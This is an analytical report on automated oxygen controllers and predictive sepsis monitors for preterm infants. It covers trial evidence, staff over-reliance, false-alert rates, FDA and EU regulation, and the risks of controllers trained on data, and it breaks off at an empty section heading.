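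The protocol's better safeguard is probably its charting requirement. Staff must record both the FiO2 and the average need on the infant's chart, and keep the ventilator display showing SpO2 and FiO2 over time. For infants born before 32 weeks who need more than 25% oxygen, they must also record the share of each shift spent in, above and below the target range. A nurse who writes down successive oxygen readings of 30%, 36% and 42% is likely to notice the rise.

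With OxyGenie, staff can connect a module that sends the ventilator's SpO2 reading to the bedside monitor, so the infant needs only one sensor. But the monitor then stops showing its own SpO2 reading, and it no longer sounds SpO2 alarms or sends them to staff phones. The protocol therefore tells nurses to turn up the ventilator's alarm until they can hear it well outside the room.

This arrangement spares fragile skin and gives staff one number to follow. But the controller, the ventilator's alarm and the monitor then all depend on the same reading, and the frozen signal on the Sophie showed what can go wrong. Bergen reserves OxyGenie for infants born before 32 weeks and gives priority to the smallest and sickest, so the most vulnerable infants may have no second oximeter.

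Infants on PRICO have a second oximeter, connected to the bedside monitor, but its alarm limits are 75% and 100%. The upper alarm can never sound, because SpO2 cannot exceed 100%. If PRICO acted on a falsely low reading and gave too much oxygen, a nurse would have to notice that the two screens showed different values. The protocol warns that the values may differ anyway because the devices calculate SpO2 differently. This warning is accurate and useful, but it also gives a busy nurse a reason to ignore a real fault. The British survey and the review from the unit that follows CLiO2's baseline both mention that differences between displays cause difficulty or anxiety for staff. In that unit, nurses reposition or replace the sensor, which usually removes the difference.

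Helse Bergen extended the protocol's validity in May 2026. The protocol still states that research has found less BPD with automated control, although FiO2-C, published a few months earlier, found no clear difference. Staff who believe the controller protects an infant's lungs may be more reluctant to switch it off.

### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and even conscientious staff can do it. A nurse who has checked a controller several hundred times and found nothing wrong has good reason to attend to another infant, but that record also makes it harder to stay alert for the one time the sensor has slipped.

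Researchers usually study over-reliance by giving clinicians automated advice, such as a suggested diagnosis, making some of it wrong, and counting how often clinicians follow the wrong advice. These experiments can show that a person's judgement shifts towards a wrong suggestion, but their findings apply only partly to oxygen control.

A clinician who receives advice has to decide before anything happens to the patient. An oxygen controller has already acted, so the nurse may never have to agree or disagree, and over-reliance means failing to look. Controller errors are also much rarer than the wrong advice in experiments, which has to be frequent enough to measure its effect, perhaps one case in every five or ten. Going by the few software incidents in FiO2-C, a nurse could work with a controller for years without seeing one, and vigilance is probably harder to keep up then than in an experiment.

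Other differences favour the nurse. A nurse can see the infant's colour and breathing and has a heart-rate monitor, whereas someone judging a single scan may have nothing else to go on. Many failures also develop over minutes or hours, so the nurse has more than one chance to catch them. Applying an error rate from an experiment on diagnosis to a neonatal unit would be wrong.

Direct evidence would be better, but the trials of these controllers were designed to measure oxygen levels, manual changes and, in the case of FiO2-C, health. The reviews by Rocha, by Kaltsogianni and colleagues and by Stewart and MacVicar report no study that measured:

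- how long a nurse takes to notice that a controller has failed or is acting on a false reading;
- whether staff recognise infection or worsening lungs later under automated control;
- how often nurses check the FiO2 trend;
- how many overrides were justified, and how many justified ones nobody made.

Researchers could measure how long clinicians take to notice a failure without putting an infant at risk. Salverda describes plans for a bench model of a preterm infant, on which engineers could compare ventilators under the same conditions. Researchers could set up a similar model at a simulated cot, freeze the SpO2 signal, and time how long nurses take to respond while also looking after one, two or three other infants.

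The FiO2-C investigators could perhaps answer the question about infection from existing records. If they kept detailed logs of FiO2, they could compare the two groups on the time from the first sustained rise in oxygen to the first blood test or dose of antibiotics.

### Loss of manual skill

Nurses still need to adjust oxygen by hand when a controller fails, reaches its limits or is unavailable. If manual changes fall from 55 a day to 6, nurses get about a ninth of the practice. A nurse who trained at Leiden after it made automated control standard may have little experience adjusting oxygen by hand for a whole shift.

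It is unclear whether routine automation makes nurses worse at manual control. The units in the TarOx study of PRICO all used automated control routinely, yet in the trial's manual periods they kept infants in the target range slightly more of the time than the average in the 14-centre study from 2006, before these controllers were in routine use. This gives no sign of a serious loss of skill, but the target ranges were different and nurses may try harder than usual in a trial. The comparison also doesn't measure how quickly a nurse can take over in an emergency, when a lack of practice would matter most.

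Clinicians also need some understanding of how a controller calculates the next FiO2, according to one of Salverda's propositions. The CLiO2 reset shows why. A nurse who did not know about the slow baseline would see only that the infant's SpO2 stayed too high.

### Saved work and the number of nurses

Staff mostly like automated control. After Leiden introduced it, staff there were reluctant to go back to manual control because automation had reduced their workload, according to *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*. British users praised it for responding quickly and needing fewer manual adjustments. But six British units had tried automated control without adopting it as standard care, citing difficulties with SpO2 monitoring, poor feedback from the clinical team and cost.

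These comments show whether staff find a controller helpful, but not whether they could tell that it had gone wrong. In *Understanding the Challenges Nurses Encounter with Monitoring Technologies in a NICU*, Venkatasubramanian, Ranalli and colleagues report more detailed interviews about monitoring equipment in general, with seven nurses at one American unit. The nurses had some difficulty with every part of the monitoring system, and the problems grew with the number of infants in their care. Experience helped in only a few situations. The study did not focus on automated oxygen control, but a nurse supervising a controller relies on the same kinds of sensors and alarms.

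Zhang, Du and Shi conclude in their meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of automated adjustment of inspired oxygen in preterm infants*, that automated control eases the workload of medical staff. Franz and colleagues suggest that units might safely use it to reduce workload. A hospital manager might see the saved work as a reason to employ fewer nurses, but a count of manual changes is a crude measure of workload because it leaves out the time spent checking sensors, adjusting limits and supervising the controller.

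By a rough calculation, automated control would save little time. Plottier's figures imply about two fewer manual changes an hour for each infant, which would save two minutes if we guess that each change takes a minute. A nurse with two infants has 30 minutes an hour for each, and a nurse with three has 20, so automated control would make up for only two of the ten lost minutes. With the smaller saving in Rocha's trial, it would make up for about ten seconds. Fewer interruptions may help a nurse beyond the minutes saved, but they would not replace the lost time at the cot.

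Cutting staff would also weaken the main safeguard against masking. *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care* argues that masking is generally not an issue, especially where there are enough staff to observe infants closely and continuously. The review also calls for research on automated control in places with few staff and little money. A controller may help units there the most, because their manual control is likely to be worst, but they also have the fewest people to notice when it hides a problem.

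## What happens when a monitor only warns and the clinician decides?

In predictive monitoring, software estimates the risk that an infant is about to become seriously ill, and staff make every decision about care, including whether to examine the infant, take blood or start antibiotics. The best-tested system in newborns warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In its randomised trial, fewer infants died when staff could see the warning score, but it is still unclear how the score helped.

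### How a heartbeat becomes a risk score

A healthy infant's heart rate varies slightly from beat to beat. In the hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, this variation often shrinks, and the heart occasionally slows for a short time. *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* (Moorman, 2022) reports that many of these decelerations are too small to set off a low-heart-rate alarm. The average heart rate is also little help, since it rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute near the time of diagnosis, according to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*.

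The HeRO (heart rate observation) monitor combines three measures because measuring variability alone does not work well. Each deceleration adds variation, which can make a sick infant's heartbeat look normally variable. The first measure is the standard deviation of the intervals between beats. The second, sample asymmetry, picks up decelerations, and the third, sample entropy, helps to identify a flat heart rate interrupted by spikes. A logistic regression, a formula with weights fitted to earlier infants' records, converts the three measures into a probability of sepsis in the next 24 hours.

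The screen shows the infant's relative risk of sepsis, updated every hour, with a graph of the past five days. A score of 1 is the average risk, and a score of 2 is twice the average, which can sound more alarming than it is. In the trial data, the average risk of proven sepsis in the next 24 hours was 0.62%, so a score of 2 meant about 1.2%, or 1 infant in 80.

### The randomised trial

Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, tested the monitor in nine American units between 2004 and 2010. They randomly assigned 3,003 infants with a birth weight under 1,500 grams and analysed 2,989. Every infant had the monitor, but staff could see the score for only half. The investigators taught staff to examine the infant and consider blood tests when the score rose, but the protocol did not require any particular response.

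| Outcome | Score displayed | Score hidden | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off the ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Death | 8.1% | 10.2% | 0.04 |
| Death, birth weight under 1,000 g | 13.2% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |
| Days in intensive care | 59.6 | 58.7 | 0.47 |

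Displaying the score reduced the rate of death by an estimated 22% (hazard ratio 0.78, 95% interval 0.61 to 0.99), but the true reduction could be anywhere from 1% to 39%. If the estimate is right, displaying the score for 48 infants saves one life.

This evidence is good but not conclusive. The main outcome narrowly missed significance, and death was one of four secondary outcomes, so chance is a more plausible explanation for the difference in deaths than it would seem from the p-value alone. But death is hard to misjudge, the trial office checked every death against the medical record, and no unit had higher mortality with the score displayed. The monitor's manufacturer supplied the equipment and the data-management software, and two investigators owned shares in the company. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial.

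Staff did only slightly more testing and treatment when they could see the score. They took about 10% more blood cultures and gave antibiotics for 5% more days, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. Moorman suggests that staff avoided about as many investigations because of low scores as they ordered because of high ones. Some clinicians in the trial agreed, but the trial did not measure this.

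### Why did fewer infants die?

The obvious explanation is that staff suspected sepsis sooner and gave antibiotics earlier. Moorman and colleagues could not test this because nobody can tell exactly when sepsis begins in a preterm infant. They state that the trial did not study the mechanism.

Indirect evidence suggests that displaying the score reduced deaths mainly among infants with sepsis. Among infants with proven sepsis, 36 of 358 died within 30 days of the first episode when the score was displayed, compared with 61 of 379 when it was hidden. That difference of 25 deaths accounts for most of the overall difference of 30. In a follow-up analysis, *Septicemia mortality reduction in neonates in a heart rate characteristics monitoring trial*, Fairchild, Schelonka and colleagues (2013) reported 30-day mortality after sepsis of 11.8% with the score displayed and 19.6% with it hidden. They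 found no significant effect in infants who never had sepsis. Infants whose score was displayed also had fewer large, sudden rises in the score before diagnosis, which would fit with staff catching the illness earlier.

Comparing only infants with sepsis gives weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because seeing the score could change which infants are diagnosed. Extra blood cultures might find milder cases and make sepsis look less deadly. That probably did not happen here, since proven sepsis was slightly less common in the group whose scores were displayed. Even so, Fairchild and colleagues say only that the benefit was "possibly" due to earlier diagnosis. Moorman later wrote that the mechanism "was as intended", a stronger claim than the trial supports.

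Other secondary analyses need similarly careful interpretation. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of heart rate characteristics monitoring to improve survival* cites better survival without neurodevelopmental impairment, but only among infants who developed a bacterial infection. Moorman also cites shorter hospital stays. Swanson, King and colleagues looked for this effect retrospectively in three subgroups in *Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Length of Stay Reduction*. But in the trial as a whole, the average stay was about a day longer when the score was displayed.

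Interviews with 22 clinicians at the University of Virginia, where the monitor originated, suggest that the score did not work by itself. Staff there largely ignored it at first, according to *Diffusing an Innovation* (2019). One screen served six to nine beds, and some people had to stand on tiptoe to read it. Managers then told nurses to record the score every four hours and to alert a doctor or nurse practitioner if it reached 2 or rose by 2. One nurse practitioner called this the turning point. Early on, a score above 2 led to a full set of tests, many of which she thought unnecessary. Staff later learned to treat the score as one vital sign among several.

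Moorman describes the trial as having "no alerts, alarms, thresholds, or mandated actions", but nurses in at least this unit did have a threshold for calling someone, apparently during the trial. The trial may have tested a score combined with local routines for discussing it, and a hospital that buys only the screen may not get the same benefit. Use has varied since the trial. A co-investigator told Reuters Health, in a report carried by The Doctor's Channel, that nurses at Vanderbilt, another trial site, recorded the score twice a day and doctors presented it on morning rounds. In the later study *Inflammatory biomarkers and physiomarkers of late-onset sepsis and necrotizing enterocolitis*, a heart rate monitor of this kind was running, but staff did not routinely use it in deciding whether to order a blood culture.

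### Adding oximetry and hospital records

The Virginia group's newer score, the Pulse Oximetry Warning Score (POWS), adds SpO2 to heart rate. Every 10 minutes it calculates the average, spread and shape of the readings for each signal, and how closely the two move together. Infected infants often have more pauses in breathing, during which heart rate and SpO2 fall at about the same time. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* extends the approach to NEC, using data from four units.

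In *Clinical correlates of a high cardiorespiratory risk score*, Kausch, Slevin and colleagues (2024) examined what was happening to infants when POWS rose above 6 after at least five days below that level. They found 475 such spikes in 30,666 infant-days, which would be about one every three days in a unit with 20 very small infants. Reviewers who did not know which infants had spikes checked the records around 111 spikes and 111 matched control times.

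Kausch and colleagues found confirmed sepsis near 9% of the spikes and some clinically significant event near 77%. But 50% of the control times also came near such an event, because very preterm infants often have something go wrong within any five-day window. They also report a predictive value of 52% for "suspected or confirmed" infection, which includes infants whose tests ruled infection out. The study excluded infants who died within three days of a spike, and a warning may matter most for those infants.

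In *A machine learning system enables just-in-time risk-stratified sepsis evaluations*, Kumar, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tried POWS for a narrower purpose. They calculated it for 191 occasions when doctors in St. Louis already suspected sepsis, which was present in 21. A cut-off of 2.9 identified 15 of the 21 and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 170. It caught 92% of cases below 32 weeks' postmenstrual age but only 20% from 36 weeks. Kumar and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same infants they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse elsewhere. They calculated the scores afterwards, and no doctor used them.

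Other groups train models on hospital records. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal Sepsis Prediction*, a 2026 review of 44 studies, describes six models for sepsis soon after birth. All six scored above 0.90 on a measure of how well a model ranks infants by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This score does not show how many false alerts staff would receive, because it does not account for how rare sepsis is. Both the review and the more recent *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Culture-Confirmed Neonatal Sepsis* (Badran, Al-Smadi and colleagues, 2026) were retrospective.

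There is little prospective evidence. The University of Virginia finished a study of 144 infants in October 2024. The registry entry, *Integrated Predictive Monitoring for Sepsis and Necrotizing Enterocolitis*, lists the study as observational, although its official title calls it a pilot randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes it as "behind the scenes" work with no intervention. A randomised trial published in 2025, *Safety and effectiveness of the early-onset sepsis calculator to reduce antibiotic exposure*, tested a calculator that uses a newborn's risk factors, not a continuous monitor. No randomised trial of POWS or a similar newer score appears to have reported results, so the evidence that continuous prediction saves newborns' lives still comes from the HeRO trial.

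### How many false alerts for each true one?

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alerts when the illness is rare, as figures from Kausch and colleagues illustrate. The average risk of sepsis in any 24 hours was 0.25%. With a threshold of 6, POWS detected 58% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Only 1.9% of all scores were above the threshold, so its specificity, the share of infants without sepsis that it does not flag, was about 98.1%.

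Suppose a unit cares for 20 very small infants for 1,000 days, a total of 20,000 infant-days, and counts each day as one test.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis within 24 hours | 29 | 21 | 50 |
| No sepsis | 379 | 19,571 | 19,950 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, is 29 ÷ (29 + 379), or 7%. Staff would get 13 false alerts for each true one, and 21 infants with sepsis would have no alert. Even with perfect sensitivity, when the score caught all 50 cases, staff would get nearly 8 false alerts for each true one.

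This calculation is simplified, because POWS updates every hour and an infant has many chances a day to cross the threshold. The real number of false alerts could be higher, or lower if the software ignored repeat crossings. The ratio was similar in the chart review, where 10 of 111 spikes were confirmed sepsis, or about 10 false alerts for each true one. If NEC and infections that doctors treated without a positive culture also count, 34 of the spikes were true alerts, and the ratio falls to about 2 false alerts for each true one.

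The St. Louis study also had only about 2 false alerts for each true one, even though specificity was much lower, at 81%. This was because doctors already suspected sepsis in these infants, and 11% had it. With the same sensitivity and specificity but a daily risk of 0.25%, the monitor would give about 105 false alerts for each true one. Adult hospitals have the same problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for each true one among patients, 3.3% of whom had sepsis.

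Moorman accepts that most positive results are false and prefers to display a changing risk without an alert. This avoids adding to alarm fatigue, but Kausch and colleagues point out that staff then have to remember to check the display.

### Warning compared with control

The trials do not show that warning works better than control. The HeRO trial found 2.1 fewer deaths per 100 infants, and the FiO2-C trial of automated oxygen control found almost no difference. But FiO2-C was about a third as large, and its results are compatible with a reduction in deaths as large as HeRO's. The two systems also deal with different problems, and staff have very different amounts of time to respond to them.

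Many dips in oxygen are over within half a minute, before a nurse could respond to a warning. Sepsis usually develops more slowly. Of the 58 POWS spikes that occurred near an investigation for suspected sepsis or NEC, 32 came a median of 18.5 hours before staff ordered a blood culture, and the other 26 came too late to provide any advance notice. With hours of notice, a doctor can examine the infant, order tests and see whether the score keeps rising.

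Organising treatment uses up part of any time gained by an early warning. In St. Louis, infants received their first antibiotic a median of 61 minutes after staff met at the bedside to plan the investigation. For infants who did have sepsis, it took 80 minutes.

An early warning is also useless if nobody knows how to act on it. Nima Aghaeepour of Stanford, whose team built a model that predicts complications before birth, expected doctors to welcome a forecast of NEC three months ahead. According to the Children's Hospital Association's *Making AI Actionable in the NICU* (2026), they nearly always replied, "Well, what do you want me to do about that?" A unit in Rotterdam gave its staff a more definite next step through a guideline that combined heart rate monitoring with blood tests for inflammation (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined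 with biomarker screening*).

With a warning system, a false alert affects the infant only if a person acts on it. This matters because unnecessary antibiotics disturb an infant's gut bacteria and encourage resistance. If software gave antibiotics at every alert in the worked example, it would treat 13 infants without sepsis for each infant with it. An oxygen controller is better suited to acting alone, because low oxygen is common, the sensor measures it directly, and the controller can reverse a wrong change within minutes if the next reading is correct.

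An infant still gets ordinary care if a warning system fails or staff ignore it, whereas a failed controller may deliver the wrong amount of oxygen until someone steps in. But a warning system can also do harm if staff rely too much on a low score. In St. Louis, 6 of the 21 infants with sepsis scored below the cut-off, and a doctor reassured by these scores might have delayed their antibiotics.

Staff see a warning system's false alerts, and the Virginia clinicians learned from them which high scores to act on. Staff get less feedback from a controller because SpO2 can stay normal despite the controller's mistakes. Some of a warning system's errors are also hard to recognise. If an infant recovers after early antibiotics and the blood culture is negative, nobody can be sure whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

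Using automated oxygen control and a warning monitor on the same infant could create a further problem, which none of these studies tested. *Future perspectives of heart rate and oxygenation monitoring* (Williams, Ascherl and colleagues, 2025) lists masked signs of deterioration among the limitations of automated oxygen control. POWS detects unstable SpO2 and does not use FiO2, so a controller that steadies SpO2 could hide some of those signs from both the warning software and the nurse. HeRO uses only the heartbeat and might be less affected, although preventing dips in oxygen could also prevent some of the heart rate decelerations it detects. Adding FiO2 to POWS might restore some of the missing information, but researchers would need to test that on infants under automated control.

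## What do regulators require, and do the rules fit a controller that learns?

Regulators expect the manufacturer of a closed-loop device to show that it fails safely and that staff can step in when it does. On paper, these rules fit today's neonatal oxygen controllers fairly well. They fit a controller trained on data less well, because a safety test is most convincing when engineers can predict how the software behaves and the version they tested is the one in use. The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight, but that duty probably doesn't cover fixed-rule controllers, and it doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028.

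### What the FDA asks of a closed loop

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the patient and automatically adjust treatment in response. One of its examples is a ventilator that changes FiO2 according to SpO2. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can use another approach that satisfies the law.

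FDA recommends a fallback mode, the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops automatic control. Its example is a drug pump that continues at a preset rate after a sensor disconnects, much like PRICO's backup FiO2. The device should indicate to the user why it changed mode and what treatment it had been giving. Manufacturers should also allow for the time a user needs to react.

A fallback mode helps only if the device detects the fault. The FDA wants manufacturers to test what happens when a sensor signal is noisy or drops out. The Sophie ventilator could have passed such a test and still acted on its frozen reading, because the test would have covered a frozen signal only if someone had thought to include one.

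The guidance also covers limits on how much treatment a device can deliver and how fast it can change the amount. It recommends a log of mode changes, automatic adjustments and staff interventions. Researchers could use these logs to study overrides, but not how often nurses checked the screen.

FDA uses newborns as an example of how an oximeter accurate enough for monitoring may not be accurate enough for oxygen control. The controller is meant to control the saturation of arterial blood, but it has only the oximeter's estimate. Manufacturers should also have a way to notice when another company changes a component they depend on. For example, the newer Masimo sensor reads lower than the old one.

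### Testing the nurse as well as the machine

The FDA lists several risks that arise when people supervise automation. Users may rely on the device too much (complacency) and lose skills. They may also believe the device without verifying what it shows (automation bias), or lose situational awareness, so that they know less about the state of the patient or the device.

FDA's guidance also warns of masking. Its remedy is to display current and past amounts of treatment, with alarms where necessary. For oxygen control, this means the FiO2 trend and alarm suggested earlier.

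FDA's most demanding recommendation is that, when instructions rely on the user to recognise danger and intervene, human factors testing should show that this reliance is an adequate safeguard. The experiment suggested earlier, in which nurses at a simulated cot face a frozen SpO2 signal, would be one such test. Manufacturers may have run similar tests without publishing them.

A short test would still miss complacency that builds over months of correct operation. The FDA acknowledges that some errors appear only in realistic use, and recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes. It also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in practice sessions, which a neonatal unit could do without waiting for a manufacturer.

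### The standards for controllers and alarms

FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, for much of the engineering detail. Manufacturers following the standard specify how quickly the controller responds, how far it overshoots the target and how long the measurement takes to settle. In the earlier worked example, SpO2 levelled off at 97%, overshooting the 93% target by 4 points. Manufacturers also analyse disturbances, which for a preterm infant would include apnoea, suctioning and a change of position.

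A companion standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarms. FDA says that manufacturers should evaluate any alert they rely on to control a risk as an alarm condition. If a message that the controller has reached its oxygen ceiling is supposed to bring a nurse to the cot, it has to work as an alarm. But a manufacturer applies the standard to its own equipment, which is only one source of the alarms a nurse hears in the room.

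### European device law and authorisation

Rule 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts a treatment device in class III, the highest-risk class, if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples include closed-loop systems, a description that automated oxygen controllers seem to fit. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law, must assess a class III device before it can be sold. Some ventilators approved under the previous law can stay on the market during a transition period, so not every controller in use has been classified under Rule 22.

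The regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including malfunctions that could have caused death or serious harm but did not. The usual deadline is 15 days after the manufacturer learns of the incident. It is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and 2 days for a serious threat to public health. National law determines what hospitals must report. Faults that nobody recognises at the cot still go unreported.

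Several of the European units described earlier have used CLiO2, PRICO or OxyGenie routinely, which is good evidence that these controllers reached the market lawfully. It does not show which certificates are current or which software versions they cover.

It is less clear whether any of the six controllers compared earlier is authorised in the United States. FDA's guidance includes oxygen controllers among its examples, but that does not mean FDA has cleared any particular product. A hospital would need to check whether the oxygen function itself is authorised, because a ventilator's clearance may not cover every option sold in other countries.

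### Does the AI Act cover a fixed-rule controller?

The EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The central requirement is that the system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, but include reinforcement learning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle a disputed case.

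On this reading, CLAC, PRICO and SPO2C are probably not AI. A lawyer could argue that the rule-based controllers are, because the Commission counts some expert systems (programs that reason from knowledge encoded by specialists) as AI. But a controller that raises FiO2 by a set amount when SpO2 falls follows a rule and does little that resembles reasoning.

Adaptive controllers are harder to classify. The Act's recitals mention systems that derive models from data, and a purely adaptive controller corrects its model of the infant as readings arrive. But the Commission excludes some software that only estimates values for an established physical model. OxyGenie's half-hourly recalculation of the infant's baseline also looks more like arithmetic than learning. Whether a controller can adapt after sale does not determine whether it is an AI system, because under the Act an AI system may or may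 not have that ability.

The definition could also exclude the HeRO monitor, the warning system with the best trial evidence. HeRO uses logistic regression, a long-established method, and the Commission treats some uses of it as basic data processing. The Act may therefore cover neither HeRO nor the controllers in routine use.

### Who would have to oversee a trained controller?

A controller trained on data would almost certainly count as high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets two conditions for AI in regulated products to count as high-risk. The AI must be a product covered by the listed safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must require third-party assessment. A component counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health, whatever its manufacturer intended. The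 Commission's example is software that makes a gas appliance more efficient but could cause carbon monoxide to form if it failed.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this principle to the Act in July 2026. Software is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience. A manufacturer could not avoid the high-risk rules by selling an oxygen controller as a way to save nurses' time.

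Article 14 of the Act, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
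- stop the system in a safe state.

The last requirement is harder to meet for an oxygen controller than for software that gives advice. An infant still needs some level of oxygen after a nurse stops it, so a stop button is safe only if the fallback FiO2 is suitable.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers most of what meaningful oversight needs, but neither article limits the number of infants per nurse or sets a time within which a nurse must notice a fault. A hospital could document good training and still leave one nurse with too many infants to supervise.

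### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties for AI in medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For devices already on the market by then, the duties apply only after a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether that deadline covers a ventilator in a public hospital may depend on whether the hospital counts as a public authority.

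The Commission could also narrow these duties before they begin. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equivalent or better protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. It can limit Article 14 on oversight and Article 12 on logging, among others, but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to assign competent staff.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger change, still under discussion, that would move medical devices to a different list in the AI Act, Section B of Annex I. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a further Commission act imposed them. The July amendments did not include this change. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* notes that the European Parliament and industry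 groups wanted the change, but the final compromise kept both sets of rules in force for devices.

The proposal is still under consideration in the separate revision of device law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The member states must also agree before the revision becomes law.

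### Controllers trained on data

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually favours actions that score well. Letting it learn this way from scratch on a preterm infant would be unethical, so researchers train it on records of past patients, called offline learning, or on simulated patients.

Work on breathing support has mostly involved adults. *Reinforcement Learning Assisted Oxygen Therapy for COVID-19 Patients Under Intensive Care* (2021) presents an algorithm that recommends an oxygen flow rate, and uses past patients' records to estimate its effect on deaths. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) aims for a policy that people can read and check. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds checks on a digital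 twin, a computer model intended to respond as a patient would. The software does not appear to have controlled a real patient's ventilator in any of the three studies.

Nobody appears to have tested a reinforcement-learning oxygen controller on newborns, but researchers have tested a similar controller for anaesthesia. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a 2019 survey, describes a controller that adjusted the anaesthetic propofol to keep a measure of brain activity near a target. Its score depended on the distance from that target, much as a neonatal controller's could depend on the gap between measured SpO2 and its target. Researchers tried it on 15 human volunteers. The trial shows that a learned controller can run a closed loop in people, but it is weak evidence about weeks of use in a 700-gram infant with diseased lungs.

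### Why past records can mislead

A record shows only what happened after the treatment that staff chose. If a nurse gave 45% oxygen and the software would have given 35%, the record does not contain the infant's response to 35%. Evaluators can look for infants whose staff made the same decisions the software would have made, but the longer the period, the fewer infants qualify. Suppose software and staff agree on 80% of hourly decisions, and each decision is independent. They would agree on all 24 decisions in a day for only 0.5% of infants (0.8²⁴), or about five in a set of 1,000 records.

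Other methods use a statistical model to estimate the missing responses. They use more records, but their accuracy depends on the model's. The model is least reliable for decisions where the software differs most from ordinary care, which are also the decisions that would make the software worth using.

Past decisions can also mislead because staff had reasons for them. Infants on 60% oxygen die more often than infants on 30%, largely because their lungs are worse. Software with too little information about the lungs could wrongly learn that giving less oxygen saves lives. Adding more measurements to the training data helps, but a nurse may have turned up the oxygen because of an infant's colour or laboured breathing without recording either.

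Neonatal oxygen control adds its own difficulties, because a chart that records FiO2 once an hour cannot show how an infant responds to changes made every second. Software trained on readings from an older sensor would also carry that sensor's bias into a unit that uses a newer one.

The choice of score also matters. Time in the target range is easy to calculate, but FiO2-C found no clear improvement in health from automated control. A controller rewarded only for steady SpO2 could score very well while masking an infection, because its score would not depend on how easily a deteriorating infant can be noticed.

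Simulators avoid some of these problems because researchers can try dangerous settings without harming an infant. But a simulated infant has only the diseases and disturbances that its designers included. Software that trains on a simulator for long enough may also learn settings that work only because of the simulator's errors. FDA generally expects the patient model used for final tests to differ from the one used to design the controller, and recommends checking the test model against independent data, steps that are even more important for a trained controller.

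### Which safeguards would still work?

Several existing safeguards do not depend on how the controller chooses an oxygen setting. The comparison below is an inference from how the three types of software work.

| Safeguard | Fixed formula | Trained, then locked | Keeps learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiO2 limits | Cap the oxygen | Cap the oxygen if separate software enforces them | Same as for locked software |
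| Fallback mode | Handles faults the device detects | May not recognise an unfamiliar kind of infant as a fault | Same, and the learning itself can go wrong |
| Log | Engineers can trace each change to a rule | Engineers can reproduce each change but may struggle to explain it | Engineers also need a copy of every version |
| Testing before sale | Covers the version sold, with fairly predictable behaviour between test cases | Covers the version sold, with possible surprises between test cases | Covers only the starting version |

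A hard limit is the most dependable of these, but it restricts only the size of an error. If staff allow 25 to 45% oxygen, a controller can still give 45% to an infant who needs 25%, or swing between the two. A second, simpler program could detect such swings and return control to the nurse.

Predictability matters to nurses as well as engineers. A nurse who knows that CLiO2 lowers its baseline slowly can reset the baseline after giving surfactant. A trained controller might have a similar weakness that nobody has described, and an update could replace it with a different one. Testing can find common weaknesses, but an infant's lungs, breathing and sensor signal can combine in more ways than anyone can test.

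Locking the software after training solves part of the problem, because the assessor, the manufacturer and the hospital then all have the same version. Adaptation within fixed bounds, as in OxyGenie, is a reasonable compromise, since engineers can test the extremes. For software that keeps learning, Article 43 of the AI Act lets a manufacturer describe planned changes in advance, so that each change does not require a new assessment. That works for a narrow adjustment with testable limits, but it is hard to see how a manufacturer could do the same for an oxygen controller that can rewrite its own strategy.

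### Are the device rules enough?

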